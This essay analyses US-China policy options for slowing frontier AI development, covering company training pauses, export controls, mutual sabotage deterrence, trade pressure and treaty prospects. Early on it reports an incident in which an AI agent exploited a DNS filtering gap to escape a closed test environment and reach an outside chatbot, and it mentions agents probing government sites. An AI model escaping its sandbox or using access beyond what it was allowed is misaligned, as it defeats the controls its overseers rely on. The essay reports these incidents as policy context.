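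People can support the same domestic limits for different purposes. Lifland reads Amodei as implying that domestic measures could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years and probably an international agreement, and values a unilateral slowdown largely as a way to get that agreement.

### What companies have done alone

OpenAI has stopped work on its best models more than once, but never for long. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (18 August 2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) described a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by practising tasks.

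The next pause followed an incident on 20 September. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article, reports that an AI agent in a closed test environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The agent used the gap to reach a public chatbot outside the environment. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a human team received it three minutes later.

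OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused the training and evaluation of its latest models, while ChatGPT and its other public services kept running. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the 11-day pause from 20 September to 1 October.

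According to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Altman had already told a staff meeting in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement could be difficult to reach.

Anthropic's measures have been similarly modest. After incidents of its own over the summer, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training, 北京商报 reports. In November, it postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

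Anthropic also adopted a waiting period, but of 14 days instead of the 60 to 90 its chief executive recommends. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it". Lifland thought practising the method had some value, even though the delay would last only weeks. Lifland expected the postponed training run to matter even less, because the rest of Anthropic's research continued.

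These episodes show that a large AI company can stop training and start again without much harm to its business. They provide little evidence about how long a government could hold back a whole industry, because each company stopped while its competitors carried on.

### What safety rules cost the lead

Supporters of AI regulation often say that it would barely affect the race with China. They may be right about most regulation, but the argument does not extend to a real slowdown. Scott Alexander quantified the supporters' argument in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025).

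The laws under discussion at the time required companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help to cause mass casualties. Alexander guessed that the testing might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a single leading model. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delay would bring the full cost nearer to 1 percent, and he allowed another 1 percent for later demands such as outside audits, for a total of 2 percent. The United States had about ten times as much AI compute as China. If it could train a model 10 times as big as China's best without the rules, it could train one 9.8 times as big with them.

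Three of Amodei's five principles (risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators) are rules of roughly this kind. They may make AI safer without reducing the lead much, but for the same reason they would not delay AI development much unless the government used the results to block something.

Limits on compute could slow AI much more than lighter rules would. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research. A 15 percent cap would cut that by more than three-quarters, and the 5 percent cap in the August proposal would cut it by more than nine-tenths. Astral Codex Ten accepts that the threat from China would become a relevant objection to rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially, particularly if China had solved its chip shortage by then.

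### The objection that China would win

Donald Trump made the objection in September, just after meeting Xi Jinping. According to Condon, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. Supporters of a unilateral slowdown argue instead that a country so far ahead has room to slow down, and can speed up again before it loses its lead.

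Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the American advantage comes less from being a few months ahead than from having about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a leading Chinese one. Extra chips do not speed up research in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack therefore estimates that the American company could do research about 1.9 times as fast if the two companies' models were equally good.

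If that is right, the American company could cut its research speed by nearly half and still keep up with the Chinese one. The United States could then slow the frontier to China's pace without losing any of its lead, for as long as it kept its advantage in compute. Slowing the frontier further would work only until China caught up.

The published proposals seem to go beyond it. If the Chinese company also spent 64 percent of its compute on capability research, the American company would have about four-fifths as much compute for that work as its rival under a 15 percent cap, and about a quarter as much under a 5 percent cap. Its better models would make up some of the difference, but caps this tight would probably still let China gain ground, and the United States would eventually have to loosen them.

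Parrack also argues that a steadier pace might not slow progress overall, because accidents cause delays too. OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it had to notify more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. Avoiding such problems would offset some of the time lost by slowing down. But a pace that does not slow progress overall cannot produce a delay, so this argument cannot be the main defence of a slowdown meant to last a year.

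Even if China's models became as good as those of the United States, the United States, with nine times as much compute, could run roughly nine times as many AI workers, including for cyber defence. This would reassure people worried about an ordinary contest for economic or military power, but not those whose main fear is losing control of AI.

A unilateral slowdown needs the consent of one government rather than the two an agreement needs, but the most immediate obstacle is that the US government did not want to slow down in 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation had largely stalled, with Republicans following Trump's lead. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and may pass a bill, though the White House might not welcome it. The AI Futures Project thinks the executive could impose some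 limits without Congress, but that helps little while the president opposes them.

Parrack's case also depends on the United States keeping its advantage in compute. It would weaken if China pooled its chips in a single project while American companies stayed divided, or if export controls failed. Export controls could matter far more than safety rules. The Institute for Progress, cited by Astral Codex Ten, calculated that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage to about twofold, which would leave the United States much less room to slow down alone.

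## The case for slowing a rival by pressure instead of consent

The United States would have more room to slow down if its lead were longer, and it could lengthen that lead by holding China back. This kind of pressure is a substitute for China's consent. A government can also use pressure to get consent, for example by threatening to cut trade unless its rival signs an agreement. The two approaches can conflict, because a government that intends to keep its chip controls whatever happens cannot offer to lift them in return for an agreement.

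### Denying chips

The US government restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. A company with fewer chips trains smaller models and serves fewer customers. It also runs fewer experiments, so it finds fewer ways to get more out of the chips it has. Anthropic argues in *2028* that this handicap will grow as AI takes over more AI research, since automated researchers also run on chips.

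China cannot easily make up the shortfall at home. It lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it cannot yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Chinese companies therefore look for ways around the controls. Some smuggle chips. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Others rent American chips in South-East Asian data centres. The controls did not stop this when Anthropic wrote, because they covered selling chips but not using them remotely. Chinese companies also distil American models. Anthropic wants governments to close all three routes, and adds that a tighter limit on compute would also make distillation harder, because distilling a model takes chips.

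The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, governments have closed the loopholes, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. The lead is growing, and democracies use it to set the rules for AI. In the other, governments have done nothing or have loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, cheap Chinese AI is spreading through poorer countries, and the Chinese state uses near-frontier models for hacking and repression.

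Neither version slows global AI progress, because American companies continue at full speed in both and the world reaches each new capability when they do. In the invented example from earlier, American companies would build a system in January 2028 and Chinese companies would build it that September. Suppose tighter controls delay the Chinese system until January 2030. If American companies change nothing, the system still arrives in January 2028. But if the United States also holds back, it can wait up to two years instead of eight months without falling behind.

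Export controls therefore produce a global slowdown only when combined with American restraint. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, attributes to Anthropic and other supporters of tight controls the stronger claim that the United States can risk slowing its own development only if something also slows China. That claim is too strong for a mild slowdown if Parrack is right that the American advantage in compute already gives the United States some room to slow down. It is much more plausible for a slowdown of a year or more.

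It is less clear that a country that gained a longer lead would use it to slow down. Anthropic argues that a close race makes companies skip precautions and makes governments reluctant to regulate, so a comfortable lead should make both more careful. That may be true of some companies. But Trump cited the American lead as a reason not to slow down, and many supporters of export controls want the lead as a source of military and economic power. They would have to agree to use up the lead they had been trying to protect. None of the policies that Anthropic recommends in *2028* would commit the United States to using its lead to slow down.

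The extra time bought by strict controls could also be short, because the controls could matter a great deal over the next few years but much less by the end of the decade. Rhodium Group projects that strict enforcement would double the American advantage in compute in 2027, from 6-fold to 12-fold. By 2030 the advantage would depend mostly on Chinese chip factories. Under strict enforcement, it would be 17-fold if the factories struggled and 5-fold if they did well. Under a looser policy that let Chinese companies rent compute from American cloud providers, it would be 5-fold and 3-fold in the same two cases.

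Critics of the controls, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, say that tighter limits would only speed up China's drive to make its own chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in its chip industry years before the controls began, and that China shows little sign of catching up. Anthropic is probably right that China would want its own chips anyway. Still, a Chinese company that cannot buy American chips has a much stronger reason to buy Chinese ones, even bad ones, and those orders help Chinese chipmakers improve.

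American policy has also been unsteady. In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) allowed exporters to sell some advanced chips to China, up to half the volume of the same product they shipped to customers in the United States. In November, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, tightened them with a rule on remote access. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned customers. Rhodium Group expects the government to keep loosening some controls and tightening others, because the White House worries about Chinese retaliation and its advisers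 disagree.

Controls alone do not lead to a stable outcome. Eventually China makes enough chips or the United States uses up its lead, and the United States must then speed up again or negotiate. Even on Anthropic's optimistic estimate, that leaves a year or two, which is useful but far less than a decade. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best while the American advantage is large, so it too sees the lead as partly a bargaining tool. The AI Futures Project would turn to its Plan B, which adds measures to slow China, only if talks on a deal failed.

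### The threat of sabotage

Deterrence could in principle slow both countries at once. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang made the best-known case for it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

According to this argument, if a country came close to superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it might use the system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either possibility would give them a strong reason to disrupt the project before it succeeded, by means ranging from covert interference to open attack. Each government knows this about the others, so none of them tries to build superintelligence.

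As *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, such a standoff also slows the country that makes the threat, whereas a country in an ordinary race tries to slow only its opponent. The standoff requires no signed agreement, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the world might drift into it by default, with each country policing its own companies to avoid provoking the other. Precedents such as the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's show that states will sabotage a technology they fear. But Iran was much weaker than its attackers and Germany was already at war with the Allies, so neither case shows two nuclear powers restraining each other in peacetime.

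It is also unclear whether MAIM is a forecast of what governments will do or advice about what they should do. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford treats it as a forecast and doubts it because AI lacks most of the features that made nuclear deterrence work. There are no clear red lines, governments can't see much of what their rivals are doing, and a victim may not know who attacked it or be able to hit back.

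A recurring problem is where to draw red lines. As one example, Hendrycks has proposed drawing a line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He thinks such a project would take months to produce a superintelligence and that rivals would notice it in time. *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by MIRI that represents only its author's views, replies that this is about as late as a line could be drawn. If progress then took weeks instead of months, rivals would have no time to respond. Countries could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seemed worth a confrontation. Events since then have strengthened this objection. For example, Claude's share of Anthropic's coding has grown, but it would be hard to name the month in which that should have alarmed a foreign government.

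An earlier red line, based on what a model can do, would be hard to observe. Developers often cannot predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they can keep improving a model after its main training has finished. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this its central objection, because a country has to be able to observe a project to deter it.

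*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. The MIRI essay calls this circular. A government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it gets them only if the threat already works. It could avoid this problem by threatening something else its rival values, but that would be ordinary coercion, with a greater risk of war.

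Sabotage might not stop a project, because developers keep copies of their work and can go back to an earlier one. Even Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. The MIRI essay draws on tabletop exercises its author took part in, where participants play governments in a crisis. In these exercises, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. The essay treats this as a failure, which it is for deterrence, because a country that expects only a delay may still think superintelligence worth pursuing.

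Delay is the aim of a slowdown, though, and two countries that kept disrupting each other's projects would postpone superintelligence without any agreement. Nobody knows by how much, and a handful of games is too little evidence to estimate it. The time would also be worth less than the same amount of time under a deal. A year of it might do less for safety than a few calm months, because developers would spend much of it on secrecy and repairs, they would share little safety research with the other side, and each government would fear that the other was about to break through.

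Pressuring a rival this way would also be dangerous. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by a RAND researcher, restates their main complaint that the threat "just isn't credible", because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* argues that as companies protect their systems better, the quiet forms of sabotage may stop working, and the standoff would then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes.

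Supporters of deterrence reject the critics' view that the state threatening sabotage is the aggressor. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence is itself coercive, and that a threat to disrupt it can be a proportionate form of self-defence. Few people see it that way yet, but norms change, and mutual assured destruction would once have sounded absurd too. This is a fair reply to the charge that sabotage is illegitimate, but it does much less to answer the practical objections, since a government entitled to stop a project may still be unable to find or stop it.

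The MIRI essay's remedy is to draw the red lines much earlier, around things governments can see from outside, such as factories that make advanced chips or large concentrations of compute. That would make deterrence far more workable, but it would require the United States and China to tell each other how much compute they would tolerate, watch each other's data centres and stay below the limit themselves. Even if neither signed anything, the arrangement would be tacit reciprocity backed by threats, and both would soon have good reasons to write the limits down. Deterrence is therefore stable only in a form that looks a lot like an agreement, and otherwise requires continual sabotage.

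### Threatening trade to get a deal

Some people would openly use pressure to get an agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argued that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They concluded that the United States should be ready to push China towards a deal that binds both countries, by threatening to throttle trade.

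They identify a real problem. If two countries agree to slow down by the same proportion, the one that is ahead stays ahead, and a temporary American lead becomes a condition of the agreement. Amodei presents this as an advantage of pacing, which he says could be coordinated "without sacrificing" the American lead. A Chinese official could read the same sentence as a reason to refuse, since China may be behind today but would still have a chance of overtaking the United States if there were no deal.

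The United States could change that calculation in two ways. It could offer better terms, as it does in *AI 2040*, where the deal brings the two countries level. American leaders would then have to give up their lead, which few of them seem willing to do. The United States could instead make refusal more harmful to China, so that China would prefer even an unattractive deal. This second approach requires less of American politicians, but it works only if the threat would hurt China more than the deal would and if China believes that signing would end the pressure.

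The chip controls are a poor tool for this purpose because some prominent supporters of pacing, including Amodei, want to keep them, even though they would be the obvious thing to trade away. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, likewise says the United States should refuse to ease the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, though it supports talks about the most extreme risks. A threat of new trade restrictions avoids this problem because Washington can withdraw the threat without giving China more chips.

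Recent events offer some evidence of how China responds to such pressure. In September 2025 the United States introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. On 9 October China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and many electronic parts. Within weeks the two governments agreed to back down. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the United States suspended its rule for a year, and China suspended its new controls and agreed to license exports of several other important minerals.

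This shows that trade pressure can quickly lead to a deal with China, but the deal mostly restored what each side had before. It also shows that China can impose serious economic costs of its own. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* argues that China learned from trade negotiations in Trump's first term and has since become less dependent on the American market and acquired more ways to retaliate. Limits on AI would be a far larger concession than licences for minerals, so Washington would need a far larger threat, and American companies and consumers would bear part of the cost.

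Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, would keep safety talks entirely separate from trade and economic competition. She thinks this is necessary for each side to understand the other's fears well enough that suspicion stops being an excuse for speed. A social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks might be another attempt to contain China's technological rise. A trade threat would seem to confirm that warning. Chinese officials who worry about AI would also find it harder to argue for a deal at home, because they would appear to be giving in.

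Thorbecke's approach seems better suited to modest steps, such as exchanging information about dangerous capabilities. Goodwill alone may not persuade China to limit its AI development, and the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) thinks the Chinese government is unlikely to accept a limit. CFR also notes that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that within nine months of it the two had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. They agreed because they had just lived through a shared danger, which a tariff would not reproduce.

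If the threat worked, the result would be an explicit agreement. Goldstein and Salib are therefore proposing a way to get an agreement, which is consistent with the view that a long slowdown needs one. But China would have a reason to leave a coerced agreement as soon as it no longer feared the threat, a weakness that a voluntary agreement does not have.

### Could other countries force both to slow down?

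Countries that cannot compete at the frontier could together pressure the United States and China. Alex Amadori and colleagues have designed a treaty for these middle powers. It would come into force once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of both world economic output and world population, and neither superpower would need to join at the start.

Members would stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to countries outside the treaty and restrict imports of AI services from them. If an outsider continued dangerous AI research, members would escalate penalties in steps known in advance, from tighter export controls and sanctions to complete economic isolation. They would impose each step together, so that a superpower could not easily single one of them out for retaliation. In extreme cases, they would claim a right to use force in self-defence, arguing that the research amounted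 to an imminent attack.

Middle powers have their best leverage in the chip supply chain. American AI developers depend on companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, including ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and TSMC, which makes chips. MIRI's technical governance team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could make a halt effective even if some countries never joined. Forethought thinks that middle powers would find it very hard to catch up with American AI, but would keep influence through factories, robots and semiconductors, all of which powerful AI needs.

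The treaty's entry threshold does not measure this kind of leverage. A group of countries could have a fifth of the world's output and population and still make none of the parts that matter. The European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together have only about a tenth of the world's people, so even with nearly all the leverage, they would need India or several other populous countries to join before the treaty took effect.

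Keeping the coalition together would be harder still. The United States could offer each member a private deal to leave, or threaten to withdraw military protection, and the first to accept would avoid most of the punishment. Penalties for leaving would help only if the members already believed superintelligence threatened their survival. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* observes that old alliances and mistrust of Beijing push many of these countries towards the American side first, and urges them to keep trying to draw in both superpowers.

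Amadori and colleagues accept that sanctions might fail once a superpower is close to superintelligence, because it might put up with enormous economic losses for a chance of total victory. The remaining option would be force against a nuclear-armed state, and a threat by middle powers to use it would be even less believable than the threats behind MAIM.

In the outcome they hope for, joining becomes more attractive as the coalition grows. Each superpower could isolate the other by joining, so eventually both would join and accept the treaty's system of checks. That would be an agreement between great powers, though other countries would have drafted it and pushed them into it.

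The countries that supply advanced chips and chipmaking machines could slow AI development by withholding them from both the United States and China. Compute would then grow more slowly in both countries at once, which American export controls cannot achieve. Development would slow rather than stop, because companies could still use the chips they already had. Neither superpower would have to consent, but Taiwan and South Korea would, and both rely on the United States for their defence.

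## The case that an agreement is needed but cannot be had

Most ways of pressing China to slow down ultimately depend on China accepting a deal. Many American politicians doubt that it would ever accept or keep one, and conclude that the United States should not slow down at all.

Some opponents of a slowdown argue that if the United States slows down and China doesn't, China will catch up and the world will gain little time. A worthwhile slowdown would therefore need China's agreement. But they expect China either to refuse or to sign and then cheat, so they conclude that the United States should continue at full speed.

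People who campaign for a treaty agree that a slowdown requires one. They disagree with those who make this argument about whether China would sign, and about what to do if it wouldn't. The case for needing an agreement is strongest when the delay would last several years, and weakest when it would last only months, because the United States might manage a short delay alone while it is ahead. Politicians who make the argument often talk about a moratorium, which is the kind of slowdown it fits best.

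### Who makes the argument

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is too simple to suppress. If every company in the democracies slowed down, he wrote, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going", because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce a deal.

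By September he wanted the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit" for AI, according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026). He had mainly changed his view of AI, which now alarmed him enough to want extra time. He was still worried about China, and told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if it chose not to slow down. But the first two of his three steps did not depend on China, so he could call for a slowdown and keep most of his pessimism about Beijing.

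Republican leaders kept to the January conclusion. On 14 September Trump posted that "Whoever wins AI, wins!" The next day the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the companies should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, takes Johnson's and Bessent's remarks from Reuters.

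In November, Bessent gave another reason for keeping the lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is a reason to stay ahead but not necessarily to go fast, because the United States could keep its lead if both countries slowed down together.

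Some opponents of a slowdown would not want one even if China agreed. If Johnson is right that companies can regulate themselves, there is little need for a deal. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. Amodei still considers a complete stop both undesirable and infeasible.

The two positions would lead to different responses if China offered a slowdown that the United States could verify. People whose only objection was that China would not agree would accept the offer, while people who think a slowdown is unnecessary or harmful would decline whatever China offered.

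### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years, and the two countries' leaders announced new channels for consultation. An assessment from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' views from Stanford, was more cautious about the new channels.

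China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that US and Chinese officials discussed AI again during trade talks just before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Bessent focused on the channel for AI incidents. At the end of the visit, the two governments announced that channel and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

The two governments gave the dialogue different names. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for AI, but the Chinese government announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which otherwise match almost word for word.

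At the time, neither government explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or how much it would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

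Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments".

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules for AI and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

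They did reach one new understanding about AI. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described a broader deal on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but this may be the same commitment.

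So the two governments can agree on something about AI even while they compete. But the military commitment restricts only how they use AI, not how fast they develop it. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", which is probably why it was possible. The dialogue and the warning channel don't limit the pace of development either. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the dialogue as coming "without a commitment to slow AI development".

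This record is weak evidence that China won't agree to a slowdown, though it is often cited as proof. Neither government publicly proposed a limit on AI development in any of these meetings, so China has not had an offer to refuse. The clearest refusal came from Trump. Xi's calls for human control don't show that China would accept a limit either, because they commit China to very little.

The next chance is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. They will also have to deal with tariff cuts and a trade truce there, and Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

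### What China says about slowing down

Xi says publicly that China and the United States compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate. In Washington he said the two countries should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other" and work together to prevent its misuse, according to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). The quoted remark sounds like a complaint about American chip controls.

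In Shenzhen, Xi Jinping asked for closer coordination to prevent the risks of AI. He also warned Trump to handle Taiwan correctly to avoid serious upheaval in relations, according to *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. An AI deal could therefore fail because of a dispute that has little to do with AI.

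Chinese officials are much less open to a slowdown. On 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay, reporters asked the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the American calls to slow down. He replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI, and called on all countries to promote open and inclusive development.

Experts quoted in Global Times went further and called the slowdown a way to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that American companies had become nervous as Chinese models improved. He argued that a leader struggling to keep its lead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would really do so. Li Yong, a researcher at a Chinese trade association, called talk of runaway AI a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming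 edge.

Some of this criticism is fair, because Amodei called for pacing alongside tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, both of which would help keep China in second place. People outside the Chinese state make the same criticism. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong whom Forlini interviewed, called the essay an attempt "to hang on to a vanishing market lead".

But the experts in Global Times also claimed that American officials who oppose a slowdown are trying to contain China. If both supporting and opposing a slowdown count as containment, Beijing cannot use the charge to tell a good American offer from a bad one. Ma's prediction was also partly wrong, because OpenAI stopped training its best models for 11 days from 20 September, though a sceptic in Beijing could dismiss so short a pause.

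Global Times does not set Chinese policy, and the people it quoted mostly work on trade and telecoms. Their comments are better evidence of how an American proposal would sound in China than of what Xi would accept in private. Two outside analysts gave Forlini different accounts of what Xi wants. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, said that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of technological power and "will pursue his own agenda". Paul Triolo, of the advisory firm DGA, said that Xi wants a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety". Both could be right, since a government can worry about dangerous models and still want its own to be the best.

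China also has its own plan for governing AI internationally, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025 and launched in July 2026. China has presented the organisation as a way to spread AI's benefits to poorer countries and coordinate rules, which fits Guo's talk of open and inclusive development. The organisation could someday host talks about limits, but a body meant to spread AI is an odd place to negotiate a slowdown, and Trump's opposition to global AI rules makes a deal with the United States there unlikely.

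### Why terms are hard to find

Even two governments that both wanted a slowdown would disagree about who should be ahead while it lasted. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China. If both countries halt on the same day, China stays behind for as long as the halt lasts, so it has good reason to reject the halt. If they instead set a ceiling at the level the United States has already reached, China catches up after eight months, which gives the United States good reason to reject the ceiling.

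The problem is slightly easier than this suggests, because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Under a shared ceiling, the United States would lose its lead in capabilities but keep most of its lead in chips, and it could pull ahead again once the ceiling rose. That should reassure Washington, but it would also lead Beijing to ask for chips as part of the deal, which the US government has become less willing to provide.

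It is unclear how much China would concede in return for the chips on offer. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, and that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own. If that is right, selling China more H200s would not be much of a concession, and the United States would have to offer something better, which its politicians would find much harder to accept.

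Another obstacle is that both countries may expect to do well without a deal. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Global Times cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports a performance gap of only 2.7 percent between the two countries' best models. Both can be true, because one is about chips and the other about models. But an American looking at chips and a Chinese official looking at models can each conclude that their own country should keep racing.

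This can prevent a deal. Suppose, for example, that Washington thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning the race, and Beijing gives itself 50 percent. At least one of them is too optimistic, but neither knows which. If each wants a share of the benefits at least as large as its chance of winning, together they want 130 percent of the benefits, so no division can satisfy both.

Now suppose both also think the race could end in a disaster that leaves them with nothing, and that a deal would remove this danger. If the chance of disaster is *r*, racing is worth 80 × (1 − *r*) to Washington and 50 × (1 − *r*) to Beijing. A deal becomes possible when these values add up to less than 100, which happens when *r* is above about 23 percent. If both put *r* at 40 percent, Washington wants at least 48 and Beijing at least 30, which leaves 22 to bargain over.

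Real governments cannot divide AI leadership into percentages, and no deal would remove all of the danger. But the example shows why two rivals who both expect to win could still sign a deal if both are frightened enough. It also suggests that American and Chinese leaders need to agree that the risk is serious before better terms can help much. In September, Trump said that his own leadership was a sufficient guardrail, and Guo dismissed the warnings as fear-mongering. If those statements reflect what the two governments believe, *r* is close to zero for both and no deal is possible. A serious accident could change those beliefs faster than diplomacy could.

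Either side might also break an agreement if the other could not catch it cheating. Poor verification makes any terms less attractive, because each government has to allow for the chance that only its rival will benefit.

### How likely a deal is

*AI 2040* puts the chance of a deal at only 5 to 20 percent. Such a low estimate is notable because a great deal of effort went into designing the deal it proposes, which is an obvious reason to be generous.

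Plan A would require a great deal of both governments, including foreign inspectors in their data centres. A limit on a few kinds of training would achieve less but be easier to agree on, so the low estimate for something like Plan A does not apply to every deal.

Second, the estimate depends on the United States as well as China. *AI 2040* assumes good decisions in Washington, but a real American government would first have to want the deal, and in 2026 it did not. Americans can do something about that part of the improbability. It makes little sense for an American official to call a deal impossible when part of the reason is that American officials won't propose one.

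Still, a friendlier government in Washington could not settle this quickly. Triolo told Forlini that any agreement on AI safety was "a long way" off because the two countries lacked even a basic understanding on the role of government or on which models to test and how. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could help with the testing questions. Sam Altman suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal.

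### Whether racing follows

Even if the pessimists are right and the chance of a deal with China is 5 percent, the case for racing still depends on showing that racing is better than everything else the United States could do without a deal.

It could slow down to roughly China's pace, slow further for some months and then speed up, or only adopt safety rules that burden it very little. Johnson's objection to a moratorium does not apply to any of these, although a slowdown that used up the whole lead would carry some of the danger he has in mind.

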